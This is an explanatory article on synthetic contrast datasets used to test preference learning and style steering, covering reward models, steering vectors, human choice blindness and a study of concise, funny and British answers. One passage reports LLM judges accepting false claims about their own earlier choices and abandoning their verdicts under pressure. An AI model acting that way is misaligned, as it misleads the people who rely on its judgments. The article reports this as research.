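# Synthetic controlled datasets for testing preference learning and style steering

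## What a constructed contrast is and what it is used to test

A constructed contrast is a pair of answers to the same question that a researcher has made to differ in only one property. Researchers use these pairs to test methods that learn a person's preferences from their choices, and methods that change a language model's writing style. Ordinary human choices are a poor test of either, because people can often say which of two answers they prefer but not why.

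Suppose someone asks how to stop rice from sticking to the pan. One answer reads, "Rinse it first, keep the heat low, and rest it, covered, for ten minutes before serving." Another reads, "Before you start cooking, rinse the rice under the tap. Then, while it cooks, keep the heat low the whole time. Once it has finished cooking, leave the lid on the pan and let the rice rest for ten minutes before you serve it." Both answers give the same instructions and are equally good advice, but the first uses 16 words and the second uses 44.

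Conciseness is the *attribute* here, the property the writer varies on purpose, and "concise" and "detailed" are its two *poles*. The two answers, together with a mark showing which is better, form a *preference pair*. A *contrast dataset* contains such pairs for many questions. For instance, the web page *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* offers 994 pairs contrasting concise and verbose answers, and about a thousand pairs each for positive versus negative stance and formal versus informal register.

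The rice answers themselves don't determine which one should be marked as preferred. A cook with wet hands may want the 16-word answer, while a nervous beginner may want the 44-word one. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, wrote contrasts of this kind for cooking questions and treated the choice of the "positive" pole as arbitrary. A dataset's builder can therefore decide which answer to prefer, for example "always the concise one". This decision is a *planted preference*, and a rule or a prompted model that chooses according to it is a *simulated user*.

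### From choices to scores

Preference learning means fitting a model to choices between answers so that it predicts or produces the preferred ones. The usual tool is a *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Engineers commonly build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's final internal state into that score. Companies then train chatbots to produce answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

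People supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect them. The standard connection is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as the usual starting point for reward modelling:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, turns the gap between them into a probability. If the concise rice answer scores 3 and the detailed one scores 2, the gap is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the concise answer wins about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings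 in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. For each preference pair, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the choice actually made. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. With a gap of 1 in favour of the concise answer, the penalty is 0.31 if the user chose it and 1.31 if the user chose the detailed one. The program adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If 73 voters in 100 pick the concise answer, the gap that fits best is about 1. If a simulated user picks it every time, a wider gap always fits better, so the gap keeps growing until training stops or an added constraint limits it. The size of the gap is then a poor measure of success. Researchers more often report *held-out accuracy*, the share of preference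 pairs not used in training that the model puts in the right order.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions, one whose answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. Both pairs differ by 1, so the formula gives 73% for each, and both are ordered correctly. Yet the losing answer to the first question scores 99 points above the winning answer to the second. A reward model that orders every pair correctly may therefore still be useless as an absolute measure of conciseness, or of any other quality, across questions.

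### Ways to change a model's style

The task is to learn what a user wants and then to *steer* the model, which means changing its output towards a target attribute. The simplest way to steer is to put an instruction, such as "answer in one sentence", before the question. It takes effect immediately and the user can drop it for the next question, but someone has to be able to describe the wanted style in words. Examples in the prompt remove the need for a description. The user shows the model one or more answers of the wanted kind, sometimes beside answers of the unwanted kind, and asks for another like the good ones. This doesn't change the model itself, but the examples take up room in every prompt.

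Further training alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The training material may be sample answers at the wanted pole or preference pairs, with or without a reward model. AI companies use this method to give a chatbot its usual manner, a practice Lambert describes as character training. The remaining method changes *activations*, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights. A *steering vector* is a direction, usually computed from the activations that the two poles of a contrast dataset produce, which a program adds to the activations at a chosen layer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), multiplying the vector by +1 typically brings out the trait, multiplying it by −1 removes the trait, and values in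 between have milder effects.

Researchers can give a method some preference pairs and hold out the rest to test whether it worked.

### Why fix the right answer in advance

When a reward model trained on a thousand real votes orders 60% of held-out pairs correctly, it is hard to say whether that is good. The same score could come from voters with no steady preference, voters who disagreed with one another, too few votes, or a bad method.

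More votes would fix only part of this, because the votes do not record an independent truth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth as labels in a mathematical dataset are. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert adds that the "chosen" answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Even the 73 votes in 100 are ambiguous. They could come from 100 people who each vary in their choice, or from 73 who always want the short answer and 27 who always want the long one. A single reward model fits both groups equally well, although two models would serve the second group much better.

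A planted preference removes the ambiguity. If a simulated user always chooses the concise answer, a perfect method orders every held-out pair correctly, and any errors must come from something other than the user's state of mind. The builder can also plant both the 73 and the 27 and check whether a method tells them apart.

The idea is older than chatbots. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games from human comparisons of short clips. Alongside the human raters, they used a "synthetic oracle", a program that always chose the clip with the higher score in the underlying task. They did this because a known reward function let them measure how well the trained system performed, whereas without one they could only watch the result and judge. On the robotics tasks, they could then compare training on 700 human answers with training on 350,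 700 or 1,400 oracle answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later took the same step with text. Because human labels are expensive, it treated one large reward model as the ground truth and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons, always in favour of the answer the model scored higher. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested each theory of how people choose on synthetic preferences that the theory described correctly, and then on human preferences.

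When a large reward model serves as the oracle, its verdict on any pair is available, but the reasons for that verdict are hard to extract from its billions of weights. Style contrasts avoid this problem. With a rule such as "always prefer the concise one", the experimenter knows the rule as well as the verdicts, and can check whether a method has learned that rule. However, because the experimenter chose the rule, the verdicts are not evidence that real cooks want shorter recipes.

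### Three uses

The most modest use of a constructed contrast is to show that a method can move output, which is what Gao and Das said their constructed sets were for. A researcher gives the method a target pole, collects new answers, and checks whether they lie closer to that pole than answers written without the method. If they do, the method can shift this attribute under these conditions.

A chatbot that writes at length by default is already near the detailed pole, so a method that seems to make it detailed may have done nothing. Testing the method in both directions, toward brevity as well as detail, helps to reveal this. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) encountered the problem in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which presents a method that tries to state the rules behind a set of choices in plain words, so that a language model can follow them. When they planted preferences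 that language models already share, such as truthful over false and polite over impolite, the model agreed with most of the choices before it was given any rules, which left little to improve. They therefore also planted the reverse preferences, along with some on which a model should have no preference: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry.

Constructed contrasts can be used to compare steering methods, about which published claims conflict. Lambert reports research in which further training gave a model a more robust character than prompting did, and also outperformed changes to activations. Anderson and colleagues grant that prompting and further training may sometimes have slightly better effects, but regard them as less reliable, especially in long contexts. These claims are hard to compare because each rests on its own data. If every method uses the same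 pairs and aims for the same poles, differences in the data can't explain differences in the results.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a steering benchmark of 7,560 questions, each with one answer that fits a target attribute and one that does not. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 4 for the attribute, for following the question and for fluency, and a low rating on any of these pulled down the combined score. On Gemma-2-9B, a plain instruction averaged 3.10 and an instruction with three example pairs averaged 3.12. The best method that changes activations reached 2.56, and the model without steering scored 0.81.

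The average hides the fact that the ranking of the two methods reverses between broad and narrow features. For broad features of language, such as being more repetitive, a simple steering vector scored 2.98 and the plain instruction scored 2.72. For narrow features, such as including the string "(i.e.,", the vector scored 0.14 and the instruction scored 3.21. A ranking of methods therefore applies only to the attributes on which they were tested.

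A comparison on synthetic data also covers only the methods that existed when it was made. *AxBench* (2025) placed activation methods, which work on a model's internal representations, "far behind" prompting and further training. A year later, in *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that a prompt strongly affects some words of an answer and hardly affects others, a pattern that popular activation methods do not follow. They trained small models to imitate this uneven effect, and the resulting method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

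A constructed contrast can test whether a method would find a preference if one were there. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. They run a test on a sample known to be positive before trusting a negative result. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) needed one because the main result of *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* was negative. Their method splits each user's preferences into a part that everybody shares and a part specific to that user. On two large collections of real choices, PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part did not reliably improve prediction accuracy. Either the users had no personal tastes that the data could reveal, or the method could not find them.

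One constructed dataset has 60 simulated users with known and conflicting tastes over ten attributes. For 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, one user preferred the answer that another rejected, so no single set of scores can reproduce every user's preferences. In one run, a reward fitted to all users together ordered 52% of held-out pairs correctly, barely above chance, while rewards fitted to each user reached 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting that user's preferences than a reward fitted to another user. On the real data, this difference was about zero.

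The simulated users may have been unrealistically easy, because they made more choices per person than PRISM supplies. Eldagla and colleagues therefore also ran a test with PRISM's real answers, in the numerical form the reward model reads, and added an artificial preference that pulled two groups of users in opposite directions. With the same number of choices per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the added preference to about 83% with it.

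This result shows that PRISM holds enough data per person for the method to find some personal tastes, though it could still miss faint ones. The added taste was half as large as the typical difference between two real answers. A person's actual liking for short recipes might be much weaker, or might take a form that the method cannot represent.

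## Why people find it hard to say what makes an answer better

Asking people what they want from an answer would be simpler than inferring it from their choices, but four things make it difficult. People often can't observe what caused their choice. They may have had no preference until someone asked for one. They recognise qualities they would not have thought to name. And since two answers usually differ in several ways at once, a vote for one doesn't show which difference led to it.

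### Causes that people do not notice

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, such as the knit or weave of the stockings, rather than by remembering how they made it.

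*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing. It argues that introspection is awareness of the process of deciding, and that the position of the stockings causes that process but isn't part of it. A shopper could therefore be fully aware of deciding and still not know what caused the decision. The distinction matters for a theory of introspection, but someone training a chatbot still needs to know what caused the preference.

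In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and on some trials used a card trick to present the rejected face as the chosen one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases they gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down, an effect the researchers called *choice blindness*. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, similarly reports that shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

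People might find it easier to keep track of their choices between written answers than between faces or flavours, which are hard to put into words. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had not selected.

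Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Their explanations of swapped answers were as long as those of their real choices and took as long to write. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to sort the explanations by the answer they described.

| What the justification described | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
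| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that were not in the answer on the page |
| The answer on the page | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither answer in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 21% are the clearest cases of people inventing reasons. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But more people described the answer they had chosen than the one in front of them, so many did remember something about their choice. Nine people who never objected to the swap described it in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed it and kept quiet. The 91% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often people missed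 the swap. It also casts more doubt on the reasons people give than on their votes, because an ordinary annotation platform stores the click and never swaps the answers.

One possible remedy is to replace the annotators with an *LLM judge*, a language model that compares answers. Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted this false report in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. However, the models could reread their own explanations. When Wu had them first reply with only a letter, four became significantly more likely to accept the false report, although the letter was still in the conversation. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

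Wu also told each model correctly which answer it had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The typical model then changed its choice 91% of the time. An explanation from one of these models is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference.

### Preferences that form during the choice

A person can be wrong about the reasons for a preference and still have the preference. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that often there was none to report until someone asked. His main evidence includes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where players considered two bets:

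- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. The experimenters then asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the risky one. Choosing and pricing both test which bet a person values more, but they gave opposite results. Slovic suggests that a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the odds.

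The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding but reproduced it. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from this literature that preferences are more like architecture than archaeology, meaning that people construct them more than they uncover them.

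People who annotate AI answers get no such feedback or penalties. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has refined how it combines annotations without asking whether those annotations are preferences. They distinguish four things a rating may reflect. A *non-attitude* is a response from someone who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference depends on which considerations come to mind at that moment. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a careless reading of it. Only a genuine preference is stable across occasions and wordings.

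Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, one of the collections of real choices on which Eldagla and colleagues tested their method, for people who had scored the same answer to the same question more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

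The researchers picked those 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the breakdown doesn't show how common the problem is. In a wider comparison of 683 pairs of near-identical items that one person had scored, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 71% of ratings of equivalent requests agreed to within 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

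Most of these ratings were fairly steady, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. A score out of 100 is also harder to repeat than a choice. Someone who rates a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply every time. A person who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a reward model can use.

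The inconsistencies do not fully cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

### What unstable votes do to a reward model

Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. To test how much unreliable labels matter, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the collection's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 2 billion.

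The *reward margin* is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer. The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 33% were. Held-out accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, so an engineer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

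The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for the difference. Suppose the concise rice answer wins 73% of votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If someone reverses a random 30% of the votes, that answer's share falls to 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.59, and the best-fitting gap shrinks to 0.37, but the answer still wins. Randomly reversing fewer than half of the votes narrows every gap but doesn't change the order of any pair, so with enough data a model can still put the answers in the right order even when the margin is halved.

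Wu tested whether models trained on corrupted labels still pick good answers. For each of 200 questions, Wu generated 64 answers, took the one each model scored highest, and rescored it with the model trained on the original labels. The gain over a random pick shrank as corruption rose, from 0.335 points to about zero at 50%. The drop to zero is expected, because labels carry no information when half of them are reversed. But the model trained on those labels still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and length.

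Random reversals are probably too easy a test, since people are more likely to waver over close calls than obvious ones. Wu therefore also reversed the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins. The smaller model then disagreed with the version trained without reversals on 40% of held-out pairs, compared with 20% after the same number of random reversals.

### Qualities people recognise but do not name

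Even a stable preference is hard to state if the person has never thought of the quality involved. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing program that suggests qualities the writer may not have thought of. For each prompt, a language model writes 30 different answers. The program finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most across these answers, and a second model reads examples from both ends of each direction and names it. The writer sees up to three sliders, with names such as "Formality" or "Vividness", and moving one applies its direction as a steering vector.

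Sixteen people revised drafts for five prompts, once with the sliders and once by typing instructions to the same model. Before they saw the sliders, they wrote down what they meant to change. Afterwards, all 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they had wanted to adjust. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, and one was neutral. Tasks took 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 with typed instructions, and participants found the work less demanding with the sliders.

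Their comments suggest that the gap was wider for some than for others. One person had asked for "more seriousness" in a workplace message, saw the Formality slider and said this was what they had meant. Another wanted a storm description to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider called "Dissonance". "I couldn't think of how to describe it," this participant said.

Formality and vividness are everyday words, so most people probably lacked the idea rather than the vocabulary. A list may supply many of these ideas. In a follow-up with eight other people, Mallavarapu and Gu compared the slider names with names suggested by an ordinary chatbot. Participants judged 81% of the slider names and 84% of the chatbot's names useful, but they judged 29% of the slider names both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of the chatbot's.

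The figure of 15 in 16 needs some caution because it relies on people's reports of what they would have thought of, and the stocking experiment called that kind of self-knowledge into question. Slovic's work also suggests that a slider marked "Vividness" may have created the wish for a more vivid text. The study can't distinguish a preference that people already had from one that they formed on seeing the slider.

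### One vote for several qualities

The sliders also did not always change just one quality. When Mallavarapu and Gu asked whether each slider changed only what its label described, the typical rating was close to neutral. Qualities are even more mixed together in ordinary preference data, where nobody has tried to separate them.

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula shows what this does to a vote. Suppose the gap between two scores is a sum over qualities:

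r(A) − r(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is how much more of a quality answer A has than answer B, and each w is how much the user values that quality. Suppose also that in every pair, one answer is one unit more concise and one unit more informal than the other. The votes then determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1, one user might value brevity at 1 and not care about informality, while another might value brevity at 3 and dislike informality at 2. Both choose the concise answer 73% of the time. If the concise answer is instead the more formal one, the first user still chooses it 73% of the time, but the second chooses it 99% of the time. Without pairs of this kind, it is impossible to tell the two users apart, however many votes are collected.

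Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the qualities that explain real votes in seven widely used datasets. Findeis and colleagues had asked language models to propose such qualities, but Movva and colleagues trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers using about four of 32 features on average. A language model put each feature into words, and a regression of the same form as the sum above estimated how each feature affected the vote when the answers were equally long. Predicting votes from the features gave about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved.

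The strongest effects in most datasets are unsurprising: people prefer direct answers to vague ones and lists to paragraphs. Many other effects depend on who is voting and where. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where the public votes between chatbots, but count against it in HH-RLHF, so votes cannot establish that people like humour in general. An informal tone also helps on LMArena, but in PRISM it is the most disliked of the general features the researchers compared.

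An example from Community Alignment, the other collection that Eldagla and colleagues used, shows how a vote can mislead. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were apparently voting against irrelevance. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely reason, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on those votes could still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant.

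Votes also don't show whether people value a quality that both answers share. PRISM and Community Alignment both told their annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for answers with diverse values, and its answers differed more in content. Because the answers varied in different ways, the two datasets could measure different preferences.

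### Preferences that people can state

Most of these difficulties don't apply to some preferences. People who want shorter answers or British spelling can usually say so. There is also good evidence that people can know the reasons for their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices.

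The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Participants also knew their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded.

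Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for their participants and varied them across the choices. A chatbot's answer comes with no such list, and readers encounter all its qualities at once. Even so, people can partly explain their judgments. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they voted as they did. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had found in the same pairs without using the explanations. The explanation matched at least one of the roughly four features present in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from those that were absent. In the DimSteer study, 16 writers rated their success as highly when they typed instructions as when they used sliders, and half would have chosen typing for their own work.

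Contrast datasets usually vary length, formality or regional spelling, which are all easy to name. A user who wants one of these can often ask for it in the prompt instead of choosing between answers. Learning from choices is most useful when users can't say exactly what they want, as when someone wants a description of a storm to be somehow more uncomfortable. Researchers can't build a test on that preference, because nobody can write the pairs or mark the right answers until someone has worked out what "uncomfortable" means. Constructed datasets therefore use clear preferences, which leaves out part of the problem they are meant to represent.

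A dataset builder can restore some of this difficulty. Reversing a known share of the votes imitates an inconsistent user, as in Wu's corruption test, and including pairs that differ in several attributes at once imitates the way attributes mix in real answers. A preference that forms during the choice is harder to imitate, because the simulated user would need a rule for how its taste depends on the answers it has just read and on the question's wording. Nobody knows that rule for a real cook choosing between two rice recipes.

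## The first study of funny, concise and British answers

Gao and Das, two researchers at the software company Intuit, wanted chatbots to write in styles that users find hard to describe. They proposed showing the model an answer the user dislikes and one the user likes, and having it describe the difference before it writes. They first tested this on real answers that the public had voted on. Those votes were hard to interpret, so they also constructed answers that differed in a way they had chosen.

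### From votes to constructed answers

The votes came from StackExchange's cooking site and from NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum where people can ask anything without fear of ridicule. Gao and Das chose cooking because its questions often have no right answer and people like different ways of making a dish. For each question with several answers, they used the top-rated answer as the good example and the bottom-rated answer as the bad example. They tested the method on 500 random samples.

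They used popularity as a stand-in for preference and ignored other influences on it, such as posting time. An early answer has longer to collect votes, so the top answer to a question about rice may just be the first one posted. The votes also don't show whether people chose an answer for its length, tone or cooking advice, and Gao and Das note that people often find it hard to explain such choices.

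They therefore had ChatGPT generate what they call simplified datasets from the same cooking site, contrasting funny with serious answers, concise with detailed, and British with American. The first style in each pair was presumably the target. Steering toward British English would move a model away from its usual output, since *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) found American English far more common than British English in the text used to train such models.

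### How the prompt works

For the rice question with a concise target, the full method runs like this:

1. The program picks another cooking question at random, such as how to stop pasta from clumping, and puts its concise and its detailed answer into the prompt. It labels them "top-rated" and "low-rated".
2. It asks the model to summarise the characteristics of the preferred and the less preferred answer. The model might reply that the preferred one is short and leaves out explanations.
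3. It asks for a top-rated answer to the rice question, with the two examples and the analysis still in the prompt.

The analysis supplies the description that the user could not give. To test whether the analysis matters, Gao and Das also ran the method with only the examples and with only the analysis. In the analysis-only version, the model still wrote its analysis from the examples, but the program then removed them to make the prompt shorter and cheaper.

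They compared these variants with two simpler prompts. One contained only the new question, and the other added one to four "plain" examples, meaning good answers without paired bad ones. Two plain examples are the natural comparison for one good and one bad answer, because they take up about the same amount of room. Choosing examples that resembled the new question, instead of random ones, made no significant difference.

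Bad examples can come from the dataset or from the model itself. In the second case, the program asks the model the pasta question without any guidance and labels its answer as the one to avoid, so the user only has to supply good examples. Gao and Das also tried this because downvoted replies may not have the faults that chatbots have. People may vote a reply down because it is rude or promotes the writer's business, which chatbots rarely do. A chatbot's own answer has the mechanical, impersonal manner that Gao and Das wanted to remove.

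Bad examples from the model worked about as well as those from the dataset. With GPT-4, their scores differed by no more than 0.002 on all three constructed contrasts. That result may depend on the direction of the test. A chatbot asked about pasta will usually answer seriously, so its own answer works well as a bad example when the target is funny. If the target were serious, the good and bad examples would both be serious, and the model would have no contrast to analyse. Gao and Das call the choice of the positive pole arbitrary, but they report results in only one direction for each contrast.

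### Scoring by similarity to a reference

For each test question, the constructed set contains a *reference*, an answer at the target pole written by ChatGPT. Gao and Das used two measures to score how similar each new answer was to the reference.

The main one is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Older measures count shared words. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", they rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead uses a language model to turn each *token*, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It compares two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Three steps turn these comparisons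 into a score:

- Recall, R: for each token in the reference, find the most similar token in the new answer, and average these similarities.
- Precision, P: for each token in the new answer, find the most similar token in the reference, and average these similarities.
- Combined score: F = 2PR / (P + R).

The other measure, embedding similarity, converts each whole answer into a single list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists.

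BERTScores can be misleading because even unrelated texts score highly, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They pair a million random sentences, take the average score b, and convert a raw score x to (x − b) / (1 − b), so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. In an example from the *bert-score 0.3.13* documentation, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.83 for the package's default English model.

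Gao and Das don't say which model they used or whether they rescaled their scores, but the scores look raw. If they used the default model, a score of 0.84 is close to what two unrelated sentences would get, and a gain of 0.01 equals about 0.06 after rescaling.

### The results

These are GPT-4's BERTScores, with bad examples taken from the dataset. The last column gives the scores for the same prompts on the real StackExchange votes, where the reference is the top-rated human answer.

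| Prompt | Concise | Funny | British | StackExchange votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.839 |
| Two plain examples | 0.880 | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| Good and bad example | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.844 |
| Analysis alone | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.868 | 0.842 |
| Good and bad example, with analysis | 0.919 | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.847 |

The combined prompt scored highest in every column, beating two plain examples by 0.039 for concise answers, 0.018 for British ones, 0.009 for funny ones and 0.006 on the votes. If it is right to assume the default model and raw scores, the rescaled score rose from 0.29 to 0.52 for concise answers and from 0.06 to 0.09 for answers to the voted questions.

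The two plain examples had surprisingly little effect. With two concise answers in the prompt, GPT-4's answers moved only 0.007 closer to the concise references. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites research on other tasks in which models often overlooked what the examples in a prompt were meant to teach and relied on their training instead.

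Neither the bad example nor the analysis helped much by itself. Compared with no examples, the pair alone added 0.006 for British answers and the analysis alone added 0.004, but together they added 0.022. Gao and Das think that each makes up for a weakness in the other. An analysis applies to any question but can be vague ("be more engaging"), while examples are specific but don't show which of their features matter.

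The study attributes the weaker results on votes to preferences that vary from pair to pair. The top answer about rice may have won because it was funny, and the top answer about pasta because it was thorough, so an analysis of one is a poor guide to the other. In a constructed set, every pair reflects the same preference. Another reason is that a popular human answer may recommend a trick that the model would never suggest, and improving the style of the model's answer won't bring it close to the human one.

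Similarity to one popular answer is also a harsh test because readers might like a different answer just as well. For the votes, Gao and Das therefore added measures that need no reference answer. GPT-4 graded the answers after seeing good and bad examples, and its grades correlated with human labels at 0.65 on StackExchange and 0.58 on Reddit. They also used DialogRPT, a model trained on Reddit data to predict which replies people will vote up. For GPT-4's answers on Reddit, replacing two plain examples with the combined prompt raised the GPT-4 judge's grade from 0.590 to 0.665, but raised the DialogRPT score only from 0.656 to 0.660. The judge's grade probably favors the method more, since GPT-4 was grading its own answers after reading the same kind of examples that had guided them.

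The clearest result comes from a task that doesn't involve style. The model had to write a sentence containing five given words, and a program checked whether all five were there. GPT-4 succeeded 85.0% of the time without examples, 90.0% with two plain examples and 94.3% with the combined prompt. This score measures exactly what the prompt asked for, whereas the scores for the style contrasts do not.

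### An older model and missing significance tests

Gao and Das tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both achieved a higher BERTScore with the combined prompt than with two plain examples, on all three contrasts and with either source of bad examples.

GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained for conversation, gave mixed results. On concise answers, it scored 0.903 with no examples and 0.920 with two plain ones. The combined prompt scored 0.910 with bad examples from the dataset and 0.922 with bad examples from GPT-3 itself. When the prompt contained a concise and a detailed answer but no analysis, the score fell to 0.895, lower than with no examples. GPT-3 mainly continues text, so it may have imitated the detailed answer instead of avoiding it, though the paper doesn't investigate this. On funny answers, two plain examples scored 0.864, and the combined prompt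 scored 0.864 or 0.863.

The two similarity measures also conflict in one of GPT-4's results. Its BERTScore for funny answers rose from 0.846 with two plain examples to 0.855 with the combined prompt and bad examples from the dataset, but its embedding similarity fell from 0.624 to 0.616. Both measures rose with bad examples from GPT-4 itself.

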